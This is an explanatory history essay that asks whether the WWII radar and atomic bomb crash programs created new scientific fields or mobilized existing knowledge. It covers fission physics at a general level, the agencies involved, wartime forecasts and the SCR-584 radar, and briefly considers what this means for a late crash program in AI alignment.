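# Wartime crash programs as evidence that scientific fields can be compressed

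## What does it mean to say that a scientific field was compressed?

During the Second World War, the United States ran two research efforts that people still cite as models of fast science. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which opened in the autumn of 1940, developed microwave radar. The Manhattan Project, which the US Army organized in 1942 around research already under way, built the first atomic bombs. Both were crash programs, research and development efforts that spend heavily and accept waste to reach a set goal as early as possible. The phrase dates from the period; by late 1940, Army engineers were building radar sets on a "crash" basis, outside normal purchasing channels.

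Admirers of the two programs argue that an urgent field need not take the decades that fields normally take, because money, talent and urgency achieved so much in under seven years. In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin found that the uranium atom can split. By 1945, that discovery had led to an industry whose bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wellerstein (2013), a historian who dislikes the comparisons people draw from this passage from "table-top science" to a weapons production system, still calls it "near-miraculous" in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. In September 1940, a British delegation brought the Americans a new vacuum tube, the cavity magnetron. By 1945, the Radiation Laboratory had worked on more than a hundred radar systems, according to Gross and Sampat (2022) in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, and MIT News credits it with designing almost half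 of the radar deployed in the war.

To say that a field was compressed is to claim that it reached in a few years a state of knowledge or technology that would otherwise have taken much longer. Nobody knows how much longer, because we can't observe how physics would have developed in the 1940s without a war. The length of the wartime effort also depends on the starting date chosen. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, a short official history from the US Department of Energy, begins the story of the bomb in the 1890s with the electron and radioactivity, which makes it half a century long. Counting from the discovery of fission in December 1938 gives six and a half years, and counting from the Army's arrival in 1942 gives three. Radar has the same problem, since the first magnetron, "a device of little promise" according to Brittain (1985), in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the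 Microwave Age*, dates from 1916. The essay *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* treats the bomb as something that became easier to build with time. If that is right, part of the $2 billion the United States spent went toward having the bomb sooner.

### Fission and radar

The nucleus of an atom contains protons, whose number determines the element, and neutrons, whose number can vary. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, with 146 neutrons, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, with 143. The two have the same chemistry, so ordinary chemical reactions can't separate them. Separating them requires exploiting a very small difference in weight.

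In fission, a nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into two pieces of roughly equal size. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass is released as energy. The split also releases a few neutrons (usually two, in uranium), and if these split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. How the reaction proceeds depends on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out; if it is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power station; and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. When *k* is 2, a single fission leads to 1,024 in the tenth generation. Neutrons that escape through the surface cause no further fissions, and a small lump has a lot of surface for its volume, so a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass.

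Slow neutrons spend more time near a nucleus, so the nucleus is more likely to capture them. A moderator is a light material, such as graphite, that slows neutrons as they bounce around in it. With enough moderator, a large stack of natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction even though only one atom in 140 is uranium-235. Such a stack is a nuclear reactor, which the wartime physicists called a pile. Inside it, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons without splitting and turns, by radioactive decay, into plutonium, which also undergoes fission. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium using chemical reactions. The Manhattan Project could therefore get its fissile material either by separating uranium-235 or by making plutonium in reactors.

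Radar is simpler in principle. A transmitter sends out a short pulse of radio waves, an aircraft or ship reflects a little of it, and a receiver times the echo. The distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo that arrives after a thousandth of a second comes from 150 kilometers away. Finding the direction takes a narrow beam. A beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial, so at a wavelength of 10 centimeters, a dish one meter across gives a beam about six degrees wide. The US Navy's CXAM set of 1940 worked at 1.5 meters and the Army's SCR-270 at 3 meters, according to Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022). For an equally narrow beam, they would have needed aerials 15 and 30 meters across, too large for any aircraft to carry. A narrow beam also makes it easier to pick out a low-flying aircraft or a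 submarine's tower, because less of the pulse strikes the ground or the sea and comes back as clutter.

Engineers knew all this before the war, but they lacked a strong source of such short waves. The cavity magnetron provided one. In it, electrons circle past hollows in a block of copper and make them resonate, much as breath does across the mouth of a bottle. Inventors in France, Russia and Japan had made earlier versions but not pursued them. The tube that John Randall and Henry Boot built at Birmingham University in 1940 was the first to give kilowatts of power at microwave frequencies, according to IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019). When the Americans switched on the British sample, they got more than 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimeters from an object that Hackaday compares to a bar of soap.

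### The agencies and the dates

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, apart from agricultural research. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) to President Roosevelt, who approved it. The committee had eight members and no laboratories. It contracted research out to universities and companies, a radical step at the time, and within a year it had started more than 200 contracts.

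The NDRC took devices only as far as showing they were practicable, and it did not cover medicine. So in June 1941 Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), again under Bush, which absorbed the NDRC and added development and medical research. Gross and Sampat put its total spending at over $536 million across more than 2,500 contracts, with a staff that peaked at about 1,500. Its research extended well beyond its own staff, and by October 1941 involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists.

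Both programs developed within this system. The Radiation Laboratory stayed there, but fission research moved to the Army in May 1943. By then the OSRD had committed $19 million to fission research and $28 million to radar. Nearly all of the Manhattan Project's eventual $2 billion came through the Army.

The dates below follow Gosling for the bomb and mostly Gross and Sampat for radar.

| Date | Program | Event |
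|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Bomb | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain it |
| October 1939 | Bomb | Roosevelt sets up a small Uranium Committee |
| 1940 | Radar | Randall and Boot demonstrate their cavity magnetron in Birmingham |
| June 1940 | Both | Roosevelt creates the NDRC, which takes over the Uranium Committee |
| September 1940 | Radar | The Tizard Mission, the British delegation, brings the magnetron to the United States |
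| November 1940 | Radar | Work starts at the Radiation Laboratory with about 20 scientists |
| January 1941 | Radar | The laboratory tests sets from the roofs of MIT |
| February 1941 | Bomb | Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovers plutonium |
| June 1941 | Both | Roosevelt creates the OSRD |
| December 1941 | Both | The United States enters the war |
| June 1942 | Bomb | Roosevelt approves pilot plants and gives their construction to the Army |
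| September 1942 | Bomb | Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, takes command of the Manhattan Project |
| December 1942 | Bomb | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 1943 | Radar | Much of the laboratory's effort shifts from research to engineering, production and deployment |
| April 1943 | Bomb | Design work begins at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico |
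| May 1943 | Bomb | The OSRD hands its fission research to the Army |
| July 1944 | Bomb | Los Alamos drops its first plutonium design and reorganizes around implosion, which squeezes the material inward with conventional explosives |
| July 16, 1945 | Bomb | The Trinity test in New Mexico succeeds |
| August 1945 | Bomb | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan surrenders |

### Which steps extra people can shorten

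Suppose a family is redecorating a house. Ten painters can paint ten rooms in about the time it takes one painter to paint one. Work that many people or teams can do at the same time is called parallel work. But the second coat in each room has to wait until the first is dry, and adding an eleventh painter won't make it dry faster. Steps that must follow one another are serial work. The family can still save time by ordering curtains to match a color before seeing it on a wall, though they may end up throwing the curtains away. A research program takes the same gamble, called concurrency, when it starts a later stage, such as building a factory, before the earlier stage has shown that it will work.

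Extra research teams can also try several solutions to the same problem. If each of five methods has a 30 percent chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 83 percent. Scherer (2007), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finds that backing more approaches is more worthwhile when the benefits are large and any single approach is likely to fail. The fission program fits that description, and in May 1942 it was pursuing five methods of producing bomb material. Gross and Sampat describe radar development as mainly sequential, with each set improving on the one before, and suggest that the science was mature enough for most of the work to be refinement. The term "crash program" therefore covers at least two different ways of working.

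### Creation, mobilization, or some of each

The dates in the table fit more than one account. The programs may have created new fields, meaning lasting bodies of concepts, methods and specialists that did not exist before. They may instead have mobilized existing knowledge and trained people for a new practical goal. Or they may have done some of each, in proportions that differ between radar and the bomb.

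Evidence for mobilization would be principles that physicists had settled before the money arrived, experts ready to be hired, and a budget spent mainly on building things. Martin and Halina take this view of the bomb in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), arguing that the project drew on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and needed very little more. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, remembered it as "mostly engineering", a remark that Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* quotes with approval. The budget supports this view only weakly, because factories cost more than physicists. Wellerstein puts about 80 percent of the spending at the two sites that produced the uranium-235 and plutonium and only 4 percent at Los Alamos, but that 4 percent could still have paid for every discovery the project depended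 on.

The starting date again affects what counts as a product of the rush. Martin and Halina start in 1942, and according to the Scientific American article, the essentials of fission theory were in place by about that summer. Fission had been discovered three and a half years earlier, and for two of those years federal contracts had been paying for some of the research. Someone who dates the rush from 1938 can include that theory.

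Evidence that a wartime program created a field would have to come largely from after the war. It would show whether other people took up the methods and whether students began to train in the subject instead of converting to it from another one. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, describe founders of new disciplines as people from a parent discipline who later take on a new professional identity. They also trace how new disciplines gave rise to their own professional societies. This can be slow, as in their account of geobiology, which begins more than two centuries before the field matured.

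Chadwick's *Foreword* (2021) offers three candidates from Los Alamos: methods for measuring nuclear properties on tiny samples, the metallurgy of plutonium, and shock-wave calculations on punched-card machines that led to the computer simulation of fluids. Chadwick is a Los Alamos physicist introducing an anniversary collection on the laboratory's breakthroughs, so the account is probably somewhat generous. Chadwick also writes that the general formulation of the fluid simulation method came only in the late 1940s. Still, these are new methods that fission theory alone would not have supplied.

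The mixed account needs evidence about individual problems. If it is right, known physics and money would have been enough to solve some of them, while others would have held up the work until somebody learned something new. The problem that led to the reorganization of Los Alamos in July 1944 looks like one of the second kind.

The answer has practical importance for people who want to speed up a young field such as AI safety. The central part of that field is AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a scenario in which leading AI scientists take the danger seriously only when some company is months or a few years away from artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), and a crash program follows. If the wartime programs created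 their fields as they went, such a late program might produce the missing science along with the product. If they mobilized existing science, a late program could only draw on what had been built up in slower years, and the most important work would be done before anyone declares an emergency. Martin and Halina warn that, for AI in general, a crash program is "a much riskier investment" when the principles are unknown or in flux.

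## How much of the science existed when the programs began?

When the NDRC started work in the summer of 1940, the physics behind radar was about fifty years old, several countries had working sets, and the cavity magnetron had been running since February. Fission had been discovered only eighteen months earlier. Physicists had a good theory of it, but nobody had measured the quantities that determined whether a bomb could work. The historian Goldberg (1995) writes in *Big Science* that expert opinion on the prospects "ran the gamut from impossible to certain".

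### Nuclear physics before fission

The idea that atoms hold enormous energy is nearly as old as the study of radioactivity. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986) collects four decades of such speculation, including a 1903 warning from the chemist Frederick Soddy that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". Nobody knew how to get the energy out. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton at Cambridge split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and Gosling puts the rate of direct hits at about one in a million. Accelerating all the protons that missed took far more energy than the hits released.

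In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who ran the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge, called talk of using atomic energy "moonshine". He limited the remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge", and on those terms it was fair, though people now quote it as an expert's blunder.

The tool that eventually worked, the neutron, was already a year old. James Chadwick had identified it in 1932 in the same laboratory. Because it has no charge, it can enter a nucleus without being repelled. From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded 63 elements with neutrons, made 37 new radioactive substances, and found that slow neutrons worked best. When they tried uranium, they split it without realizing it. Physicists did not expect a nucleus to break in half, so many took the products for new elements heavier than uranium, and laboratories in several countries spent four years trying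 to identify them. Hahn and Strassmann ended the confusion in December 1938, when their chemical analysis showed that one of the products was barium, which has 56 protons to uranium's 92.

Researchers in a small laboratory discovered fission, on which the whole bomb program rested, while working on a different question. Physics Today's *On the belated discovery of fission* calls the timing of the discovery "one of the great what-ifs of world history". If someone had identified the barium in 1934, physicists would have had five years with fission before the war instead of nine months. It's hard to see how a crash program in 1937 could have brought the discovery forward on purpose, because nobody would have known what to look for.

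### From fission to a bomb on paper

Once physicists knew what to look for, they moved quickly. Meitner and Frisch explained the barium by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, while the electrical repulsion among uranium's 92 protons pushes it apart. An incoming neutron can make the drop stretch, and if it stretches far enough, the repulsion overcomes the surface tension and the drop divides. Laboratories across Europe and North America confirmed fission within weeks, according to the review *Nuclear fission* (2026). At Berkeley, the physicist Luis Alvarez reproduced it as soon as the news arrived. Goldberg describes J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of Los Alamos, watching the signals on an oscilloscope and naming both power stations and weapons as consequences.

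The idea of a chain reaction predates the discovery of fission. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of it in London in 1933 and filed a patent application the next year, according to Nagamiya's *The Atomic Bomb* (2026). In January 1939 it was still an open question whether fission released neutrons, according to Szilard's recollections in the UC San Diego Library. Fermi thought it unlikely to release enough for a chain reaction, according to Physics Today. By spring physicists generally accepted that each fission released more than one neutron, "probably something of the order of two or three", in the words of *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008). Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris measured 3.5 that April, according to *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007). Later measurements put the average at about 2.5.

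That made a chain reaction possible in principle. Physicists next had to find out which uranium isotope was splitting. Niels Bohr argued that slow neutrons split only the rare uranium-235, while Fermi guessed that they split the common uranium-238. By March 1940 John Dunning at Columbia University and Alfred Nier at Minnesota had shown that Bohr was right, so anyone who wanted a bomb would probably have to separate the isotopes.

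Bohr and John Wheeler had meanwhile turned the liquid-drop picture into a full theory, which they published on September 1, 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (Hayes 2017), a review from Los Alamos, describes it as still the basis of our understanding of fission. The theory also allowed physicists to predict that plutonium-239, which nobody had yet made, would split readily. By May 1941, three months after discovering plutonium, Seaborg's group had found it 1.7 times as likely to split as uranium-235, which confirmed the prediction less than two years after the theory was published.

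A bomb needs fission by fast neutrons, because slowing the neutrons takes time and a slow reaction would blow the metal apart before much of it had split. How readily fast neutrons split uranium-235 depends on its cross section, the effective size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron, and nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to measure it.

*The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) describes how Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at Birmingham University, guessed the critical mass of uranium-235. In the autumn of 1939 Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass in a fast reaction, but he left out the numbers because they were so poorly known. Around February 1940 Frisch asked what would happen with a large lump of pure uranium-235. They put rough values into the formula, got an alarmingly small answer, and wrote a memorandum for the British government.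 In about ten pages, including a technical appendix, it covered the choice of isotope, the likely destruction of a city center, the radioactive fallout and the possibility that Germany was working on the same thing.

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was about 75 times too low. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, traces the error to a conjectured cross section that was far too high. The error may well have helped their case, because a memorandum with an estimate 75 times higher would have been easier to set aside in 1940, when a single laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235.

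The government instead set up a group of physicists under the code name MAUD. By July 1941 they had raised the estimate more than tenfold and still concluded that a bomb was feasible in about two years. Their conclusion is better evidence than the original memorandum because it held after a large correction to the most important number. However, the committee did badly on how to make the material. It recommended gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a porous barrier that the lighter isotope passes more readily, and it dismissed plutonium and electromagnetic separation. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, and Nagamiya counts electromagnetic separation as critical to the supply of uranium-235.

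### Radio waves and the magnetron

Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves in Germany in the late 1880s, some of them less than a meter long, and showed that metal reflects them. Radio engineers then spent decades on much longer waves, which were easier to generate at high power, and the first military radar sets used that technology. When the war began, Britain already had a chain of coastal stations watching for aircraft at wavelengths of ten meters or more. In the United States, the Navy, the Army and the private laboratory of Alfred Loomis, a wealthy amateur physicist, had experimented with radio detection. Gross and Sampat judge that the technology was still too primitive for military use at very high frequencies.

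Randall and Boot took up that problem in the autumn of 1939. Their department at Birmingham, under the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, had a contract from the British navy to find a source of short waves. Most of the group worked on the klystron, an American tube of 1937 that passes a beam of electrons through hollow metal resonators. The klystron was precise but weak, so Randall and Boot put its resonators into a magnetron, whose circling electrons can give up much more power. Randall based the shape on Hertz's original detector, a loop of wire with a small gap. Stretched lengthwise, such a loop becomes a cylindrical hole with a slot along one side, and a machinist can drill several of those into a block of copper. The tube first ran on February 21, 1940, and gave about 400 watts at a wavelength just under 10 centimeters. Engineers soon raised the power to kilowatts.

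The work took a few months, cost little and needed no new principle of physics. The tube worked before anyone could calculate in detail what its electrons were doing. For the bomb, by contrast, a fairly complete theory existed before any device did.

Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 in the same department where the magnetron was developed, within weeks of its first run. Frisch couldn't join the secret radar project because he counted as an enemy alien, but he could work on fission, which was not yet secret.

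### Known, unknown and unsuspected

Radar research began in earnest in late 1940, and bomb research about a year later. The table below shows roughly what was known at those dates. The last row could be written only in hindsight.

| | Bomb, late 1941 | Radar, late 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Uranium-235 splits and releases two or three neutrons; plutonium also splits; the liquid-drop theory accounts for fission | Aircraft and ships reflect radio waves; longer-wave sets work; the cavity magnetron gives strong 10-centimeter waves |
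| Known to be unknown | How readily uranium-235 splits with fast neutrons, and therefore the critical mass; whether a pile of natural uranium would run; which production method would work on a large scale | How the magnetron works in detail; how to build the rest of a microwave set and fit it into an aircraft |
| Not suspected | Plutonium from reactors would contain a second isotope that splits on its own, which ruled out the first plutonium bomb design | Water vapor strongly absorbs waves a little over a centimeter long; manufacturers could not simply copy laboratory models |

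The most serious gaps are in the bomb's middle row. In November 1941 American reviewers gave a range for the critical mass whose upper end was fifty times its lower end. A program could at least plan for this kind of uncertainty, because everyone knew which measurements were missing.

The plutonium problem is a less clear case than it looks in the table. Reed notes that Frisch and Peierls had already warned in 1940 that a nucleus splitting on its own might set off a bomb too early. But they were writing about uranium, and nobody could know how bad the problem would be in plutonium from a reactor until a reactor had made some. The physicist Emilio Segrè found the answer at Los Alamos in 1944.

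### The physicists

Both programs also depended on people whose training had taken far longer than building either device. Peierls took a doctorate under Werner Heisenberg in 1929, worked for Wolfgang Pauli, spent time with Fermi in Rome, and held posts at Cambridge and Manchester before Oliphant recruited him in 1937. Frisch had finished a doctorate in Vienna in 1926 and worked in Hamburg, London and Copenhagen. When Frisch asked about a lump of uranium-235, the two had about two decades of research experience between them, much of it at Europe's leading physics institutes.

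American physics had matured in the same years. By the 1930s, Gosling writes, the country had an accomplished community that was strongest in experiments, where teamwork had replaced individual research. The leading example was the Berkeley laboratory of Ernest Lawrence, who invented the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles in a spiral. Private foundations paid for most of the laboratory, and many doctoral students learned there to run large machines in teams, which was unusual when most physics experiments still fit on a bench. Lawrence later advised on staffing the Radiation Laboratory at MIT. Only a handful of MIT scientists had experience with microwaves, so the laboratory hired physicists and electrical engineers from elsewhere, many of them fresh from university, and they learned the subject there.

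Persecution in Europe brought the United States physicists it could not have trained in time, whatever it spent. Italy's race laws of 1938 threatened Fermi's wife, who was Jewish. Fermi wrote to Columbia University to ask whether an old job offer still stood. He then traveled to Stockholm with his family to collect the Nobel Prize and sailed on to New York, arriving just before the news of fission. Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, all from Hungary, were already in the country.

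These three and Fermi belonged to a group that tried in the spring of 1939 to stop the publication of fission research. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Joliot refused, and publication continued for about another year, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account. German physicists could therefore read most of the same early papers.

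The Allied governments were slow to trust émigré scientists. British rules kept Frisch and Peierls off the committee that their memorandum had prompted, though the chairman made them consultants. In 1940 Bush kept foreign-born scientists off the Uranium Committee, but the following year he brought in Fermi to head its theoretical studies.

### Two slow years

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt, drafted with Szilard's help, that warned of "extremely powerful bombs". It reached the president in October. The government's first payment, $6,000 for Fermi and Szilard's experiments with uranium and graphite, came in February 1940. For most of 1939 and 1940, private foundations paid for the bulk of the research. Bush took over responsibility in June 1940, and the program grew to only a few hundred thousand dollars. The all-out effort began in December 1941, more than two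 years after the letter.

Szilard and his friends thought the government was failing to take the danger seriously. To Bush it looked more like a problem of judgment. He was an engineer and couldn't check the nuclear physics himself. Most of the people who could were asking for money, and the subject was too new to have a pool of disinterested experts. They also disagreed with one another. In 1939 Fermi, who was running the most important American experiment, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Putting physicists and money into uranium would also take them away from radar and other projects that were more likely to help in the war. James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's closest adviser, wanted to shelve uranium until the war was over. But nobody could rule out that Germany would get the bomb first.

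In April 1941 Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, which the physicist Arthur Compton of the University of Chicago led. *Report of the Uranium Committee*, delivered in May, put radioactive poisons and ship engines ahead of bombs, and gave three to five years as an "optimistic" estimate for separating enough uranium alone. The committee asked for $350,000 and six more months of research. Bush wanted to know whether any of this could be engineered, so he added engineers to the committee and asked again. In July it gave essentially the same advice.

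Days later a draft of the MAUD report arrived from London, and within three months Bush was briefing Roosevelt on a bomb. Without making a new discovery, the British had worked out what fast neutrons would do in pure uranium-235. Compton's committee had discussed bombs only in terms of slow neutrons, more than a year after Frisch and Peierls had explained on paper why a bomb needs fast ones. At least some of the delay therefore came from reviewers studying the wrong reaction. When Bush ordered a third review that autumn, he told Compton to address critical mass and destructive power, and had a usable answer by November 6. Conant had already changed his mind. In September he told the physicists, "Now you put before me plans for making a definite, highly effective weapon", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014).

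Bush's policy of paying for inexpensive experiments and waiting for the results was reasonable given what he knew. But some of those results depended on more money, because physicists needed enriched uranium to measure fast fission properly and couldn't get it without a bigger budget. More funding in 1940 would probably have brought those measurements forward, though nobody can say by how many months.

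### Compton's forecast

Compton wanted the third report to estimate the time and cost, because the government could hardly act without them. As he later told the story, the engineers Bush had insisted on adding refused to estimate either. They said there weren't enough data, although they had all the data that existed. So Compton proposed three to five years and some hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected.

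The committee was a little bolder in the report itself. In the copy at the National Security Archive, it expected bombs "within three or four years" if the country made every possible effort, and put the cost of a separation plant at $50 million to $100 million. Goldberg gives the committee's figure for the whole project as $133 million. If Compton remembered correctly, the committee's engineers had declined to supply the numbers. In his covering letter to Roosevelt, also at the National Security Archive, Bush remarked that the report was more conservative than the British one, perhaps because the committee included "some hard-headed engineers".

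The Trinity test came three years and eight months after the report, within both the printed range and the one Compton remembered. The cost was about fifteen times Goldberg's figure and several times higher than even "some hundreds of millions".

The committee's date assumed every possible effort, and when the work turned out to be much harder than expected, the government kept paying, so most of the error was in the cost estimate rather than the date. The date's accuracy was also partly luck, because in November 1941 nobody had a working pile, a proven way to separate uranium or any idea of the trouble with plutonium. Other well-informed people made forecasts at around the same time that proved too early. The MAUD committee's estimate of two years would have meant a bomb in 1943, and in March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that one was possible in 1944.

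## How did the Radiation Laboratory turn one device into a hundred radar systems?

By November 1941, when Compton's committee submitted its forecast for the atomic bomb, the Radiation Laboratory was a year old and had a radar that could track an aircraft automatically. The laboratory had started with a working magnetron and a short list of military uses for it. Its staff had to invent much of the rest of each radar set, then get it into production and use.

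### From the Tizard Mission to the rooftops

In 1940 an NDRC committee under the amateur physicist Alfred Loomis surveyed American work on microwaves and found no source strong enough for radar, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In September the Tizard Mission brought one from Britain, the magnetron. The mission, led by the British scientist Henry Tizard, offered secret data, blueprints and prototypes in exchange for American ones. Britain also needed American factories because it couldn't mass-produce magnetrons, according to the American Physical Society's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*.

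Loomis's committee and the visitors spent three weeks drawing up a research program. The first project was a radar small enough for a night fighter, and the second was a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns. The third, a navigation system called LORAN, used much longer radio waves and no magnetron. Hackaday notes that LORAN and its successors guided ships and planes in the United States until 2010.

Karl Compton, the president of MIT and Arthur Compton's brother, worried about what a large secret laboratory would do to the campus, but the committee persuaded him to accept it. Lee DuBridge, a nuclear physicist from the University of Rochester, became director, with Isidor Rabi of Columbia as an associate director. They recruited most of the first staff at a conference on applied nuclear physics that MIT happened to be hosting that fall. The laboratory's name served as a cover because it suggested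 nuclear physics, which outsiders thought too immature to matter in the war.

Work began on November 10, months before MIT and the government finished the contract. By December a crude two-dish set was in its first tests on an MIT roof, and more tests followed in January. In February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes.

### Learning by doing

An aircraft has room for only one dish, so the same dish has to send the pulse and receive the echo. The pulse carries thousands of watts, and the echo far less than a billionth of a watt. A receiver sensitive enough to detect the echo would burn out if the pulse reached it. The radar therefore needs a switch that disconnects the receiver during each pulse and reconnects it within a few millionths of a second, because an echo from 300 meters away takes only two millionths of a second to return.

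The planners drew this switch as a box marked "TR", for transmit-receive. Edward Purcell, a physicist who had joined from Harvard in December 1940, recalled half a century later, "Nobody knew what was going to be in the box" (interview in Bryant, 1991, *Edward M. Purcell*). The solution was a small gas-filled gap in which the strong pulse sets off a spark that blocks the way to the receiver. The echo is too weak to cause a spark, so it passes through. The prototype was a British tube. The laboratory's first version for 3-centimeter waves was just three screws in a metal pipe, one of them sharpened, with the spark jumping through ordinary air. Purcell thought the staff didn't properly understand these switches until about the end of 1942, after well over a year of using them.

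Other parts had a similar history. The receivers depended on small crystals, and in the summer of 1942 Purcell went to England to learn how the British made ones that could survive a stray pulse. He brought back extensive notes on what he called "cookbook witchcraft". The pipe with the screws was a waveguide, a hollow metal tube that carries microwaves from one part of a set to another. Physicists already had the equations for waveguides, but few had ever designed a bend or a rotating joint. William Hansen, a Stanford physicist then working for the Sperry Gyroscope Company, came to the laboratory once a week for a time to lecture on such problems.

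Nuclear physicists were well suited to this work. They had built their own electronics before the war, and some had designed radio-frequency resonators for cyclotrons. Most were also teachers, and Purcell remembered them explaining each new thing to one another in the hallways. Russell O'Neal, a young physicist from Illinois, gave an example in an interview (Goldstein, 1991, *Oral-History:Russell D. O'Neal*). At a Tuesday evening seminar, the theorist Hans Bethe remarked that if a small hole joins two waveguides, the energy that leaks through travels back in the opposite direction. O'Neal had been looking for a way to sample a radar's signal from inside the set. He returned to the laboratory around midnight and had a working device by morning.

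### One radar from idea to battlefield

The gun-aiming project became the SCR-584. The Army's existing set, the SCR-268, had a wide beam and needed searchlights or optical sights to aim the guns at a target. The new radar's beam was about four degrees wide, which was much narrower but still 700 meters across at 10 kilometers.

The designers got around this with conical scanning. They tilted the beam slightly away from where the dish pointed and spun it so that it traced a cone. When the dish points straight at an aircraft, the echo is equally strong all the way around. If the aircraft is off to one side, the echo peaks each time the beam swings past that side. The timing of the peak shows which way the dish should turn, and motors turn it until the echo is steady. The production radar could find a direction to within roughly a sixteenth of a degree, or about 10 meters at a range of 10 kilometers.

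By May 1941 a set that worked this way was tracking aircraft and keeping a movie camera pointed at them. But to hit an aircraft, a gun has to aim ahead of it. If a shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, a bomber flying at 360 kilometers an hour moves two kilometers before it lands. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company, was developing a computer to calculate where to aim under a separate NDRC contract. Earlier computers for this purpose, called gun directors, used finely machined mechanical parts, and the companies that could make those were already stretched. Bell's director used voltages instead, and its manufacturer, Western Electric, had spare capacity. The Army ordered 200 of Bell's directors a month before tests of the prototype began in December 1941, because it wanted anything it could get in quantity. In those tests the prototype did no better than the mechanical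 models.

Engineers at the Army's Camp Evans in New Jersey redesigned the laboratory's radar, the SCR-584, to meet military specifications, according to InfoAge, a museum on the site. The complete system, including its gun director, passed a demonstration for the Army on April 1, 1942, and a contract for more than 1,200 arrived the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *SCR 584 radar*. Manufacturers built more than 2,000. The Army received the first operational unit in May 1943. A secret Signal Corps report from August 1943, reproduced in InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584*, gave the radar's range as 32,000 yards (29 kilometers) for tracking and 60,000 yards for early warning. The SCR-584 first saw combat in February 1944 at Anzio in Italy, where the Germans had learned to jam the older radar but were not prepared for the new one.

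Counting from November 1940, the laboratory took six months to track an aircraft automatically, 17 months to demonstrate a complete system, and 39 months to get it into battle. More than half of that time came after the demonstration. The encyclopedia article attributes part of the delay between delivery and combat to bureaucratic problems, which more physicists at MIT could have done little to fix.

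The early commitment to production also had a drawback. By about the end of 1942, Bell Laboratories had built a second director that was twice as accurate as the first and settled on a target in a half to a third of the time. The Army never adopted it because the first was already in production.

MIT News credits the SCR-584 with destroying 95 percent of the V-1 flying bombs that Germany sent against England in 1944. That figure can't be right for the whole campaign, since more than 2,000 reached London. Lincoln Laboratory credits a different Radiation Laboratory set, the microwave early-warning radar, with nullifying the threat. The gunners also had the proximity fuze, another OSRD product, which used a tiny radar in the nose of a shell to detonate it near its target. The combination was clearly effective, but nobody can separate the radar's contribution from the rest.

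### From models to mass production

Production was harder than the planners first expected, according to Gross and Sampat. The planners had assumed that physicists would hand over a working model and a company would copy it, but few companies had the facilities or the experience, and those that did were busy with other war contracts. So manufacturers sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about a device and draw up plans, and workshops built and tested prototypes before anyone set up a production line. Hundreds of subcontractors needed specifications and test equipment, and some had to work out new ways of packing and shipping. Toward the end of the war, manufacturers' engineers often followed a project from start to finish.

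The physicists had as much to learn about manufacturing as the companies had about microwaves. O'Neal first worked on a test set for checking 3-centimeter radars. A few days after a small New York company started making it, he asked for one more position on a rotary switch, and his horrified supervisor explained why it was too late. The supervisor also sent him to a naval air station in freezing weather to try the test set on a real plane. After half an hour, O'Neal decided to redesign it completely. The original had gone into production within six to twelve months of his arrival, which he still found "kind of amazing" in 1991.

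Experiences like this help explain why so much of the laboratory's effort had moved to engineering and production by 1943. Its staff also went to bases and to the front, where they installed sets, trained operators and mechanics, and helped commanders work out tactics. From the autumn of 1943, a British branch of about 100 people supported the air war in Europe.

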